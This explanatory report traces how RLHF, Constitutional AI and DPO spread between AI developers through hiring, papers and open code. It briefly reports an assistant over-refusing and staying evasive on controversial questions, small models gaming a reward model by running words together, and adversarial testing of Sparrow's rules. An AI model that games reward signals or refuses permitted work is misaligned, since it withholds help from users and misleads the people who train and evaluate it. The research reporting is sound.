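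RLHF did little harm to large models' other abilities. Small models got worse at standard tests, but those with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better when the prompt contained no examples and about as well when it contained some. Models that had first specialized in code got better at programming. These results mattered for adoption because OpenAI's researchers had worried that developers would reject a safety technique that made models less capable. Bai and colleagues saw little reason to deploy a model without RLHF.

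They also measured how far the model diverged from its starting point as reinforcement learning raised its reward score. For much of the training, the gain in score was proportional to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, so doubling the gain took about four times the divergence. A team could use a relationship like this to judge the value of further training.

Training one assistant to be both helpful and harmless was harder. A reward model trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance at picking the harmless reply, and one trained mainly on harmlessness also did much worse than chance at picking the helpful one. Training on both kinds of data fixed much of this, but the assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. Bai and colleagues partly blamed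 their own instructions, which told crowdworkers to pick the worst reply. Those choices showed the model what to avoid, but rarely what a good refusal looks like.

### Sparrow

DeepMind described its assistant, Sparrow, in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, September 2022). Irving was the last author, the position that usually goes to a project's senior researcher. The team started from Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, and split good behavior into 23 written rules, including bans on threats, financial advice and claims to have feelings.

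Raters chose the best of several replies, and their choices trained reward models to predict which replies raters prefer. In a separate task, raters received a single rule, tried to trick Sparrow into breaking it, and recorded whether they had succeeded. These records trained another model to predict whether a reply broke a given rule. Reinforcement learning then used the scores from both kinds of model. Judging whether a reply is a threat is easier than judging whether it is harmful in general, and the developer learns which rule is failing.

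Sparrow could also search Google and show the rater the passage it relied on. When it gave evidence for a factual answer, raters found the answer plausible and supported 78 percent of the time. People who tried to make it break a rule succeeded in 8 percent of conversations. The method did less to reduce biases that appear only across many answers, because each rule applies to a single conversation, and the training sometimes made these biases worse.

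Researchers who change employers may bring research interests as well as techniques. At OpenAI, Irving had proposed that AI systems debate each other to help people judge claims they can't easily check. Sparrow's search feature fits that interest, and Glaese and colleagues suggested debate as a possible next step for Sparrow.

Ideas also spread through papers. Glaese and colleagues borrowed Anthropic's division of good behavior into helpful, honest and harmless, replacing "honest" with "correct". They took their cycle of rating and retraining partly from OpenAI's summarization paper. Sparrow was a research prototype, and its makers wrote that the rules needed substantial expansion before real-world use. The paper is therefore evidence that the method spread to DeepMind, but not that DeepMind had it in production. Anthropic put the method into production in March 2023, when it released its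 assistant, Claude.

### Constitutional AI

Anthropic's next paper, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), replaced part of the human feedback with AI feedback. People still compared responses for helpfulness, but an AI compared them for harmlessness, guided by about ten written principles that Anthropic called a constitution.

The first stage uses self-criticism. The team took an assistant trained only to be helpful and gave it requests from earlier red-teaming, such as one for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi. The assistant recommended an app. The training program then prompted it to identify what was harmful about that reply, and it answered that the hacking would invade the neighbor's privacy and might be illegal. When prompted to rewrite the reply without the harmful content, the assistant advised against the idea. The program could repeat this cycle several times,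 drawing a principle at random each time. The team then trained a fresh pretrained model on the original requests paired with the final rewrites, leaving out the criticism.

In the second stage, the newly trained model writes two replies to each harmful request. Another model reads a principle and both replies, and answers a multiple-choice question about which reply fits the principle better. The probability it gives each option becomes the training target for a reward model. If it gives reply A an 80 percent probability, the reward model learns to score A higher than B by the natural logarithm of 80/20, about 1.4 points, under the same Bradley-Terry formula OpenAI had used for human choices. The team trained the reward model on both these AI judgments and the human comparisons for helpfulness, then ran reinforcement learning as before.

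This was a small change for a team that already ran RLHF. The process started with a helpful assistant trained by RLHF, used harmful requests from Anthropic's earlier red-teaming, and kept the reward model and reinforcement learning. The team wanted to fix the assistant's evasive answers, which its crowdworkers had rewarded. Changing the policy on refusals with human labels means collecting thousands of new comparisons, while a developer using a constitution can edit a sentence and have the AI judge the replies again. Outsiders can also read the principles, whereas nobody can work out the overall policy implied by tens of thousands of labels.

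Crowdworkers judged the resulting models less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels for harm. The comparison somewhat favored the new method because Anthropic had told the crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies, while the older models had learned from people who rewarded evasion. The result shows that AI feedback can replace human labels, but new human labels collected under the new instructions might have narrowed the gap.

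The Chinese company DeepSeek, which had no part in inventing the method, also used it. In its December 2024 technical report on DeepSeek-V3, the company wrote that it had used the constitutional AI approach, citing Anthropic's paper. For open-ended questions, whose answers no program could check, DeepSeek had the model rate answers by vote and used the votes as training feedback. DeepSeek credited this with much better results on subjective evaluations. It offered the model to the public, so this counts as production use, although the company aimed more to improve answers in general than to reduce harmful ones.

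### What a new employee brings

Economists who study labor mobility use the term "learning by hiring" for when a firm gains skills by recruiting people from a more knowledgeable one. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to AI, where much of the practical knowledge changes quickly and few people have it.

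The chatbots of 2022 offer some evidence that researcher moves helped spread RLHF. InstructGPT, Anthropic's assistant and Sparrow all used reinforcement learning on human comparisons, and all came from organizations that employed authors of the 2017 paper. Google's LaMDA and Meta's BlenderBot 3 came from teams that included none of those authors. Both teams collected human ratings, but they asked for scores rather than comparisons and used no reinforcement learning, although they had access to the same published papers and Google owned DeepMind.

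Five systems are too few to prove anything, and Google and Meta may have considered RLHF and decided it wasn't worth the effort. But in the dispute over ChatGPT, Oliver Habryka had asked to see companies outside Christiano's circle develop the method independently, and in 2022 Google and Meta had not done so.

OpenAI's summarization team had monitored how often labelers agreed with researchers, and reached 77 percent. Anthropic's team instead selected crowdworkers by spot-checking their writing, guessing that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also judge well. Agreement was only about 63 percent, but the assistant still worked. A newcomer following the 2020 paper would probably have copied the monitoring, while people who had worked on the earlier projects had some basis for deciding which precautions they could drop. Anthropic then published its approach, including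 the mistake with the red-teaming instructions, so the next team could learn about both from the paper.

*Pathways to AGI* (2026) argues that developers lose "operational understanding" when senior people leave, that safety-minded researchers tend to leave OpenAI for Anthropic or new ventures, and that what they discover there will have little direct effect on OpenAI's models. The last claim would follow if know-how traveled only with people, but DeepSeek's use of constitutional AI shows that a paper can be enough, at least for a developer that already has the machinery for reinforcement learning. Researchers also sometimes move from Anthropic to OpenAI. In 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on safety at Anthropic, as its head of preparedness, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Recruits Anthropic AI Safety Veteran Amid Senior Staff Departures*.

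### How often researchers change employers

Moves between the leading developers are common. Nolan (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that Zeki Data had analysed 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. DeepMind was still hiring about two people for each one it lost, down from 12 in the spring of 2023. Anthropic hired 22 for each departure in 2025, and OpenAI 5.7.

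An earlier analysis by the venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) found the same pull toward Anthropic. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and nearly 11 times as likely in the case of DeepMind, Fortune (2025) reported. Of the people hired between 2021 and early 2023, 80 percent were still at Anthropic two years later, compared with 78 percent at DeepMind and 67 percent at OpenAI, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. The third of recruits who left OpenAI took what they had learned with them.

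Both firms used public profiles, which miss some people, and neither separated safety researchers from other employees. SignalFire expected some of the imbalance because Anthropic was a fashionable young company and DeepMind had a large, long-serving staff to recruit from.

Such moves are easier in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, because a state statute from 1872 voids nearly all contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. Trade-secret law still bars them from taking confidential files or disclosing secrets, but they can use their general skills immediately. Schulman left OpenAI and announced his move to Anthropic in the same month.

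DeepMind is based in London, and English courts will enforce a non-compete clause if it is no broader than is reasonable to protect the employer's business. British employers can also require several months' notice and pay people to stay at home during it, which is called garden leave. The field moves fast enough that some of a researcher's know-how goes out of date during six months of leave, but the leave doesn't delay anyone who learns the method from a paper.

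It is hard to say how much these restrictions slow the spread of safety methods. Many people have moved from DeepMind to Anthropic, which suggests that the restrictions don't stop it, but DeepMind also employs people in California. Gaps between jobs are poor evidence too. Irving had about four months between DeepMind and the British government, and has said he spent them on family travel, walks around London and some mathematics.

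### Hiring is also a market

The term "non-market" is open to objection here because the know-how plainly has a price: developers compete for these people with very high salaries and, at OpenAI and Anthropic, with stock that could rise sharply when the company goes public. Li and colleagues found that this competition matters to investors. They mapped moves between firms from 2010 to 2022 and scored each firm by its position in the network of AI hiring. A rise of one standard deviation in that score was associated with a company value about 2.3 percent higher the next year, after accounting for the size of the firm's AI workforce. This association doesn't prove that hiring caused the gain.

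The new employer pays the researcher, though, not the laboratory or funder behind the method. The method spreads outside the market only in this sense, but this is the sense that matters for follow-on funding, because the total doesn't include a former team member's salary at another company. Not everyone moves for money, either. In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving explains that safety work at a developer also speeds up AI progress, and that he was uneasy about this.

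Anthropic is harder to reconcile with the claim that measures of follow-on funding miss safety research. ARPA-E counts new companies as one sign of success, and former OpenAI staff who had worked on RLHF founded Anthropic, one of the most valuable start-ups in history. In September 2025, Anthropic raised $13 billion, nearly as much as ARPA-E's project teams had raised in total by September 2024. An evaluator who gave RLHF credit for the companies its inventors founded would have ranked RLHF above ARPA-E's whole portfolio.

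RLHF was only a small part of what attracted investors to these researchers. Amodei had also helped to build GPT-2 and GPT-3 and to set OpenAI's research direction. Investors put $124 million into Anthropic in May 2021, almost a year before it published its assistant, presumably because its staff knew how to build very large models. Kahn and Goldman (2026) reported in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* that Schulman's next employer, Thinking Machines Lab, reached a valuation of $12 billion and then lost several key employees back to OpenAI. Valuations like these depend heavily on who works at a company.

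DeepMind would add nothing to the same count. Google had owned it since 2014, so Irving's arrival created no company and attracted no outside investment. His team still built an RLHF assistant within months of Anthropic's.

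## Open code and data for human-feedback training

Anthropic and DeepMind both employed people who had helped invent RLHF. Groups without such people had to learn it from papers and published code and data. TRL, a free library of training programs, is the most widely used of these resources, with about 3 million downloads a month. Its users range from students to companies, but hardly any companies have disclosed using it to train a commercial model.

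### OpenAI's 2019 code

In September 2019, OpenAI published *lm-human-preferences*, the code for its GPT-2 experiments with human feedback. It included programs for training a reward model and for training GPT-2 against that model. OpenAI also released its labelers' choices and some trained models, so other people could repeat the training without hiring labelers. The release did not include software for collecting new labels, and OpenAI had tested the code only on the smallest GPT-2, about a sixth the size of the model used in the experiments.

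OpenAI did not maintain the code. It marked the project as an archive and, after moving the accompanying files from Google's cloud service to Microsoft's, warned that the programs might no longer work. The code Stiennon and colleagues released for their later summarization paper is also marked as an archive. Both releases were still useful because other programmers could read them to see what OpenAI had done.

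### TRL and trlX

Leandro von Werra began TRL (Transformer Reinforcement Learning) as a personal project. According to *trlX* (Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues, 2023), TRL was a rewrite of OpenAI's 2019 method, at first for teaching models to write in a positive or negative tone. OpenAI had used an early version of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning toolkit, while von Werra used PyTorch, which most researchers now prefer. The project later moved to Hugging Face, a company whose website is the main place for sharing AI models and datasets.

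In October 2022, an open-source group called CarperAI started trlX, which it said was inspired by TRL. Several of its developers also worked for Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. They wanted to train much larger models, up to 70 billion parameters. PPO makes this difficult because the computer has to hold the model in training, a copy of the starting model for the drift penalty, and the reward model, all at once.

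Havrilla's team saved memory in two ways. Following DeepMind's Sparrow paper, they froze many of the model's layers so that the model in training and the starting copy could share them. They also used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small set of additional ones. For a model with 6.9 billion parameters, LoRA trained only 0.03 percent as many parameters and cut memory use to about a third. Together, the two methods let people run RLHF on a medium-sized model with a single consumer graphics card.

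Weights & Biases' tutorial *Implementing RLHF*, published in January 2023, about six weeks after ChatGPT's release, showed readers how to re-create OpenAI's summarization experiment with trlX. It used a free six-billion-parameter model, OpenAI's public comparison data and scripts that anyone could copy. In Havrilla and colleagues' own version of the experiment, human judges preferred the summaries of the 6- and 20-billion-parameter RLHF models more than 70 percent of the time over those of same-sized models trained only by imitation.

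### Anthropic's preference data

RLHF code is of little use without preference data, and few outside groups could afford to collect much of it. Anthropic released the preference comparisons it had collected for its 2022 assistant.

CarperAI added a worked example on this dataset to trlX, according to its release notes. Havrilla and colleagues then used part of the helpfulness data to train assistants with between 160 million and 20 billion parameters. In 72 percent of comparisons, their best reward model picked the reply that Anthropic's crowdworkers had preferred, and each additional 10,000 comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.8 percent. Judges preferred the RLHF assistants to imitation-trained ones of the same size at least 60 percent of the time.

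Havrilla's team also used the data to examine why OpenAI had reported an "alignment tax" and Anthropic had found little or none in its larger models. Only OpenAI had trained its model to imitate example answers before using reinforcement learning. The team tried both approaches. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, their 6.9-billion-parameter model scored 56 percent before any of this training. Its score fell to 40 percent after imitation training and hardly changed after reinforcement learning. A model trained with reinforcement learning alone scored 61 percent. Most of the tax apparently came from the imitation step, at least with their data, although the 20-billion-parameter model lost some ability on LAMBADA even without it.

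Meta also used public comparison data to train Llama 2, a chat model that it released for commercial use. Its 2023 paper on the model lists Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons among the training data for the reward models, along with OpenAI's summarization comparisons. Meta started with such public datasets while it collected more than a million comparisons of its own, and kept using the public data afterwards. It had released BlenderBot 3 without reinforcement learning a year before Llama 2. The public data probably saved Meta some time, but Meta didn't depend on it because it could pay for a million comparisons of its own.

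### Making the old code run again

Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) describes an attempt to reproduce OpenAI's 2019 work exactly. Shengyi Huang, Tianlin Liu and von Werra got the original code running, wrote a new version in PyTorch, and compared the two versions' *learning curves*, which track measures such as the reward during training.

Part of OpenAI's dataset was lost or corrupted and was replaced with similar text. The code needed eight graphics processors because it couldn't split the work into pieces small enough for one. Nvidia's newer A100 processors were incompatible with the old version of TensorFlow, and the 16-gigabyte version of the older V100 had too little memory. That left machines with eight 32-gigabyte V100s, which only Amazon's cloud service offered, at about $31 an hour.

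The new version's curves matched the original's very closely on the two writing-style tasks. Getting there required the team to find a difference between the toolkits that neither OpenAI's paper nor its code would have revealed. Both toolkits offer an algorithm called Adam, which decides how far to move each of a model's parameters after a batch of examples. Slightly simplified, the size of the move is:

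step = learning rate × m / (√v + ε)

Here m is a running average of the recent gradients (the directions and sizes of the corrections computed from the examples), v is a running average of their squares, and ε is a small constant that keeps the step from becoming huge when v is close to zero. In TensorFlow, ε stays fixed. PyTorch, with the usual defaults, in effect multiplies the same ε setting by √(1 − 0.999^t) at step t. That factor is about 0.03 at the first step, so the constant is roughly 30 times smaller than in TensorFlow, and parameters with small gradients move much further. The difference fades as training continues.

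PyTorch's version of the Adam optimizer may have done some damage early in training. After two rounds of training on the same data, the model trained with it had drifted about six times as far from its starting point as OpenAI's version, measured by KL divergence. The largest increase in the probability of any token (a word or piece of a word) was 1.8-fold, compared with 1.2-fold in OpenAI's version. The problem was worse for a larger GPT-2. The team wrote its own TensorFlow-style Adam, and the early numbers then matched OpenAI's.

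Hugging Face did not reproduce the 2019 summarization results. One training run took almost four days and would cost about $3,000 at Amazon's price. The runs were also unstable, and the team couldn't get a model to copy whole sentences as reliably as OpenAI's had.

### Twenty-five details

A second study, based on OpenAI's 2020 paper, covered summarization. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) used OpenAI's public comparisons to train models from Pythia, a free model family, to summarize Reddit posts. The models had 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They repeated the training four times at each size with different random starting conditions, and published the failures as well as the successes.

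Their 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models beat the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released. OpenAI's GPT-3.5, used as the judge, preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones nearly 80 percent of the time. The outsiders had shown that the method worked outside OpenAI and, as OpenAI had reported, worked better as models grew. They hadn't shown that they had improved it, because both winning models were at least twice the size of OpenAI's.

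GPT-3.5 is an imperfect substitute for human judges. It may have rated the RLHF models' summaries higher because they were longer, although these models still beat imitation-trained models when the team compared summaries of similar length. Results for the smallest models are harder to interpret because their reward model matched GPT-3.5's preferences on only about 40 percent of pairs, below the 50 percent expected by chance.

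The paper lists 25 details of the data, the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Three of them show how much a newcomer could get wrong after reading only a description of the method.

**Marking the end of a text.** A training program handles many texts at once and pads the shorter ones to the same length. It ignores the padding when it calculates corrections to the model. Programmers often use the model's end-of-text marker as the padding, which makes the program ignore the real end markers too. The model then never learns to stop, and its summaries run on too long. Huang and colleagues avoided this by using a separate padding marker. CarperAI's release notes for trlX also list several fixes to the way it added, removed or preserved end markers.

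A reward model produces a score after every token, but its training uses only the score at the end marker, so the others are meaningless. In one example from the study, most of the others were between −7 and −2, while the score at the end marker was 0.65. A program that reads the wrong position will train the language model on noise. A summary that reaches the length limit without an end marker has no valid score. Huang's team gave such summaries a fixed score of −1, which also taught the language model to finish in time. They suspected that OpenAI had done the same, because its 2019 paper described a similar penalty.

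**Switching off dropout.** *Dropout* is a common technique that disables random parts of a network during training so that it doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. It interferes with PPO, which compares the probability that the updated model gives a token with the probability it had before the update. Before the first update, the two should be identical. With dropout on, the same model gives a different probability each time, so PPO responds to changes that never happened, and the drift penalty becomes unreliable too. OpenAI mentioned this in one short sentence of its 2019 paper.

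Mistakes like these are hard to notice because the program usually keeps running. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a worse one, in which a code change reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would probably have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the drift penalty, and the text stayed fluent. Because labelers had been giving very low ratings to sexually explicit text, the model learned to write only that. The researchers were asleep during the training and discovered the problem when it had finished.

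Training could fail even with every detail right. Two of Huang and colleagues' four smallest models earned high scores from the reward model by running words together without spaces, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to human-written ones less than 20 percent of the time.

Outsiders recovered much of this practical knowledge from the published code, but the 2024 study appeared more than three years after the paper it reproduced. This delay suggests that a paper alone was a slow way to learn the method thoroughly. It doesn't measure how long outsiders took to learn it, because other groups outside had working RLHF systems well before the study appeared.

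### TRL as shared infrastructure

Huang and two of his co-authors on the 2024 study are among TRL's nine listed authors. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026) announced version 1.0 on March 31. By then TRL had more than 75 post-training methods, including DPO and GRPO, which is a form of reinforcement learning that needs less memory than PPO.

Programs that depend on a library can break when its developers rename a setting or change a default. The new version of TRL has a stable part, where the developers promise to signal such changes through the version number, and an experimental part, where anything may change without notice. The company's summary of the stable part includes reward-model training, DPO and GRPO, but not PPO, the algorithm TRL was first written to run. A method moves into the stable part if enough people use it to justify the work of maintaining it.

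The promise was necessary because other projects had come to depend on TRL. Unsloth and Axolotl, two tools for customizing models, run on top of it and have thousands of users between them, so a careless change in TRL could break both. LLaMA-Factory, another popular tool, uses TRL for some of its methods. Many people therefore use TRL without choosing it, and perhaps without knowing that they have it.

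Hugging Face compared TRL with eight alternatives at the time of the release. The figures for five of them show that two common signs of popularity can differ widely. On GitHub, the site where programmers share code, users can star a project, which works like a bookmark.

| Library | Downloads per month | GitHub stars |
|---|---|---|
| TRL | 3.0 million | 17,800 |
| torchtune | 370,900 | 5,700 |
| veRL | 101,600 | 20,200 |
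| LLaMA-Factory | 25,600 | 69,000 |
| OpenRLHF | 3,600 | 9,200 |

### Who uses it in production

Hugging Face wrote that its TRL library "now powers production systems", but named no company that uses it this way. It also acknowledged that most uses are private and that it can't see most of the software that depends on the library. Its statement is credible evidence of some production use, since the maintainers hear from users whose systems break. It doesn't show how many companies use TRL in production or how large their models are, and neither does the download count, which also includes students, researchers and automated reinstallations.

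The description of Hugging Face's *TRL* on the Python package index says that Meta used DPO for Llama 3 and that the Chinese company DeepSeek used GRPO for its reasoning model R1. These statements are about the algorithms and don't mean that either company ran TRL's code. A frontier developer would have good reasons not to. In Hugging Face's own comparison, several rivals handle very large models better, and veRL's developers had tested it on a model with 671 billion parameters. Companies that train models of that size also have engineers who can write their own training code. TRL probably matters more to smaller companies that adapt a free model to their own needs.

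Open code may be most useful to a frontier developer as a reference. An engineer can check a private program against TRL, or copy the fix for the end marker, without leaving any public record, so nobody knows how often this happens.

### Who pays for free code

Hugging Face, a venture-funded company, pays people to work on TRL, and both reproduction studies ran on its computers. Hundreds of outside contributors have also worked on the library. The company has a commercial reason to support this work, because TRL loads models and datasets from its website and can upload the results there, which brings the site more users.

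TRL's license lets anyone use the code, including in commercial products. Nobody has to pay the OpenAI researchers whose method it started from, so this is non-market diffusion. But investors' money helped make it possible, so a free library like this is not evidence that safety methods can spread without commercial support. A follow-on funding figure for the 2019 research would leave that money out, because Hugging Face's investors were funding another company with a much broader business.

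trlX had commercial support too, and lost its momentum quickly. Stability AI employed some of its developers, and the library included scripts for running jobs on the company's computers. Louis Castricato, who had led the CarperAI team and was also head of language models at Stability AI, had left both by December 2023. Castricato (2023), in *trlX*, a one-page abstract for a workshop that month, gave the nonprofit research group EleutherAI as the new employer. CarperAI's developers last changed the code on January 8, 2024, according to the repository record for CarperAI's *trlx* (2022).

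The departures may explain why work on trlX stopped. CarperAI's developers may also have seen less need for a second library once TRL had added tools for training across many processors, which had been trlX's main advantage. By March 2025, trlX had about 4,600 stars and 98 unresolved issues. Its license allows anyone to take over the code, but they would probably have to update much of it before it could train a current model. Hugging Face had reached version 1.12 of TRL by August 2026, five months after version 1.0.

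## Direct preference optimization: a university paper adopted by model developers

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on preference data without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Six Stanford researchers published it in May 2023, and fourteen months later Meta reported using it on a model with 405 billion parameters. DPO is the clearest example among the methods covered so far of a method spreading through a paper, though it may not count as safety research.

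### Deriving the loss

The reinforcement learning step of RLHF has an exact mathematical solution. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used this solution to merge that step with the training of the reward model.

**The best model for a given reward.** With the same symbols as before, RLHF tries to maximize the average of r(x, y) − β × log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)), which is the reward for reply y to prompt x minus the penalty for drifting from the starting model ρ. The ideal result, written as a formula, is

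π\*(y|x) = ρ(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of ρ(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) over every possible reply, which nobody can compute in practice. No model can do better than π\* because the quantity to be maximized equals β × log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence of π from π\*. Training can't change the first term. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when π and π\* are identical.

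**The reward in terms of the model.** Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β × log(π\*(y|x) / ρ(y|x)) + β × log Z(x)

So if we know the best model for a reward, we can calculate that reward, except for a term that depends only on the prompt.

**The constant cancels.** The Bradley-Terry formula predicts a labeler's choice from the gap between two rewards. Both replies answer the same prompt, so β × log Z(x) is the same for both and disappears when we subtract one reward from the other. For a preferred reply A and a rejected reply B, this leaves

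margin = β × [log(π(A|x) / ρ(A|x)) − log(π(B|x) / ρ(B|x))]

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−margin))

As with a reward model, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the labeler's choice, but here training adjusts the language model itself. The paper's subtitle is "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model".

Suppose β is 0.1 and training has raised the log-ratio of the preferred answer to +2, making it about 7.4 times as likely as it was under the starting model. Suppose training has also lowered the log-ratio of the rejected answer to −1, making it about 0.37 times as likely. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3, so the implied probability of the labeler's choice is about 0.57 and the loss is about 0.55. Before training, both log-ratios were zero, the probability was 0.5 and the loss was 0.69.

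Each correction makes the preferred reply more likely and the rejected one less likely. Its size is proportional to the probability the model gives to the wrong choice (0.43 in the example), so pairs that the model already confidently ranks correctly have little effect. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model's text could degenerate without this weighting.

"Direct Preference Optimization" also proves that the shortcut doesn't restrict which preferences a model can learn. Any reward function can take this form once we add or subtract a constant for each prompt, which changes neither the predicted choices nor the best model. However, the proof concerns ideal solutions, and training on a limited set of pairs can reach a different one.

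### The Stanford experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the first, GPT-2 continued movie reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier supplied the preferences. Because the classifier's score was the true reward, the team could measure how much reward each method gained for a given amount of drift from the starting model. DPO gained more than PPO at every level of drift, even when PPO trained directly on the classifier's score.

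For the second task, summarizing Reddit posts, the team used OpenAI's public comparisons and a model that CarperAI had trained to imitate human-written summaries. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for PPO at its best setting. When people compared the two methods' summaries directly, they chose DPO's 58 percent of the time. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the reference summaries 36 percent of the time and PPO's 26 percent.

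The third task was dialogue, using Anthropic's preference data and a free model with 2.8 billion parameters. The team had no working PPO model to compare with DPO. They tried one that other people had trained on the same data, but couldn't get it to beat a model without that training. Instead, they generated 128 replies to each prompt and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. DPO did about as well as this method or better, without needing to generate 128 replies.

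These results don't show that DPO beats well-run PPO, because DPO's inventors ran the comparisons and PPO is easy to get wrong, as the later list of 25 implementation details showed. But DPO worked with almost no tuning. For a team deciding what to try, that may matter more than which method would perform better if experts ran both.

The experiments also depended on preference data, code and models that other groups had released for free.

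### From the paper to Llama 3

Hugging Face was the first prominent adopter, in October 2023. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) started with a free 7-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral AI. They trained it to imitate about 200,000 dialogues written by GPT-3.5, then trained it with DPO on UltraFeedback, a public collection of 64,000 prompts, each with four replies from different models. GPT-4 had rated the replies, so the team needed no human labelers.

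Zephyr scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a conversation test, while Meta's Llama 2 chat model scored 6.86. Llama 2 was ten times as large, and Meta had trained it with a lot of human feedback. But GPT-4 graded the test and had also rated the replies used to train Zephyr, so Zephyr may have scored higher partly because it was trained to produce the kind of replies GPT-4 rates highly.

In November, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, applied DPO to a model with 70 billion parameters. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Camels in a Changing Climate*, used Zephyr's settings and were surprised that they still worked on a model ten times the size. Their model, Tulu 2, is a cleaner test of DPO than Zephyr because they published results with and without it. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, DPO raised the 70-billion-parameter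 version's win rate from 86.6 to 95.1 percent. Scores on general knowledge hardly changed, but the score for answering questions in other languages fell from 53.6 to 35.8, possibly because of the preference data.

This second step relied on people as well as a paper. Nathan Lambert co-wrote both the Zephyr and Tulu 2 papers, and Ivison and colleagues thanked two of DPO's inventors for discussions.

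Mistral AI released Mixtral Instruct in December 2023 and let anyone use it commercially for free. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles et al., 2024) reports that Mistral trained the model by imitation and then with DPO. It scored 1121 on a public leaderboard based on people's votes, just above one version of GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 2.1, both at 1117, and well above Llama 2's chat model at 1077. Much of this was due to the underlying model, and the leaderboard can't separate out DPO's contribution.

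Meta described its use of DPO in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (July 2024). Its researchers had also tried PPO and similar algorithms, but found that DPO needed less computing power for large models and performed better, especially at following precise instructions. They trained in six rounds and collected new human comparisons in each. Meta built the assistant in its own apps on Llama 3, so a frontier developer was using a model trained with DPO in production.

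For Llama 3, Meta replaced reinforcement learning with DPO but still trained a reward model on the same kind of human comparisons. It used the reward model to pick the best of 10 to 30 outputs for each prompt, then trained Llama 3 to imitate those outputs before the DPO stage.

This record covers developers that release their models for download and publish how they trained them. Developers that keep their models private disclose much less about their training, so outsiders don't know how widely they have used DPO.

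### Why it spread so quickly

RLHF took five years to go from teaching a simulated robot to do backflips to training ChatGPT, while DPO was used to train Zephyr within five months of its publication. DPO spread faster partly because model developers already knew by 2023 that preference training was worth doing, and partly because it was much easier to run than RLHF.

PPO normally uses four models. Three are the ones that trlX's developers had struggled to fit in memory, and the fourth is a "value" model, which estimates how well a half-written reply will turn out. In *Lecture 4* of a course on post-training, Lambert estimates that each takes about 14 gigabytes if it has 7 billion parameters, or about 56 gigabytes in total, before counting the memory that training itself uses. DPO needs only the model being trained and a frozen copy of the starting model, or about 28 gigabytes. It also avoids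 the slow step of writing new replies during training, because it only computes the probabilities of replies already in the dataset.

Rafailov and colleagues printed the code for the loss function in their paper, and it is fewer than ten lines long, not counting comments. A programmer who already had code for imitation training could add it in an afternoon. Hugging Face soon added it to TRL, the library that Tunstall and colleagues used to train Zephyr. They reported that each training run took two to four hours on 16 graphics processors.

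Public preference data removed the remaining expense. Zephyr and Tulu 2 both depended on UltraFeedback, which was free to use. Without such data, DPO would have been much less useful to groups that couldn't pay labelers. DPO also couldn't replace imitation training. When the Zephyr team applied DPO directly to Mistral's pretrained model, the resulting model performed terribly.

Without DPO, open developers would probably still have had some form of preference training. Meta had used PPO for Llama 2, and Xwin-LM, a project from the same time as Zephyr, also used it. Xwin-LM's 7-billion-parameter model scored 6.19 on MT-Bench against Zephyr's 7.34, but its 70-billion-parameter model did slightly better on AlpacaEval than Tulu 2 with DPO. The Stanford paper's effect was therefore probably to make preference training cheaper and bring it to more groups sooner. That is less than the list of adopters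 suggests, but still a large effect for a single university paper.

### Where the method goes wrong

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. In the worked example they were +2 and −1. If they were −1 and −4, the gap would still be 3 and the loss would still be 0.55, but the preferred answer would be less likely than before training. The lost probability has to go to other replies, which may include some that no labeler has seen.

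*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) gives a small example with three possible replies. A labeler prefers the first to the second, and the starting model never produces the third. A model can satisfy this preference and minimize the DPO loss by giving the first reply a probability of 10 percent, the second zero and the third 90 percent. PPO wouldn't do this, because its penalty applies to whatever the model writes, including replies missing from the data.

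Meta ran into a related problem with Llama 3. The model sometimes repeated itself at the end of an answer or stopped abruptly. Markers that begin and end a message appear in both the preferred and the rejected reply, so the loss pushes their probability up and down at once. Meta's researchers excluded the markers from the loss and added a small term that rewards the model for keeping the preferred reply likely.

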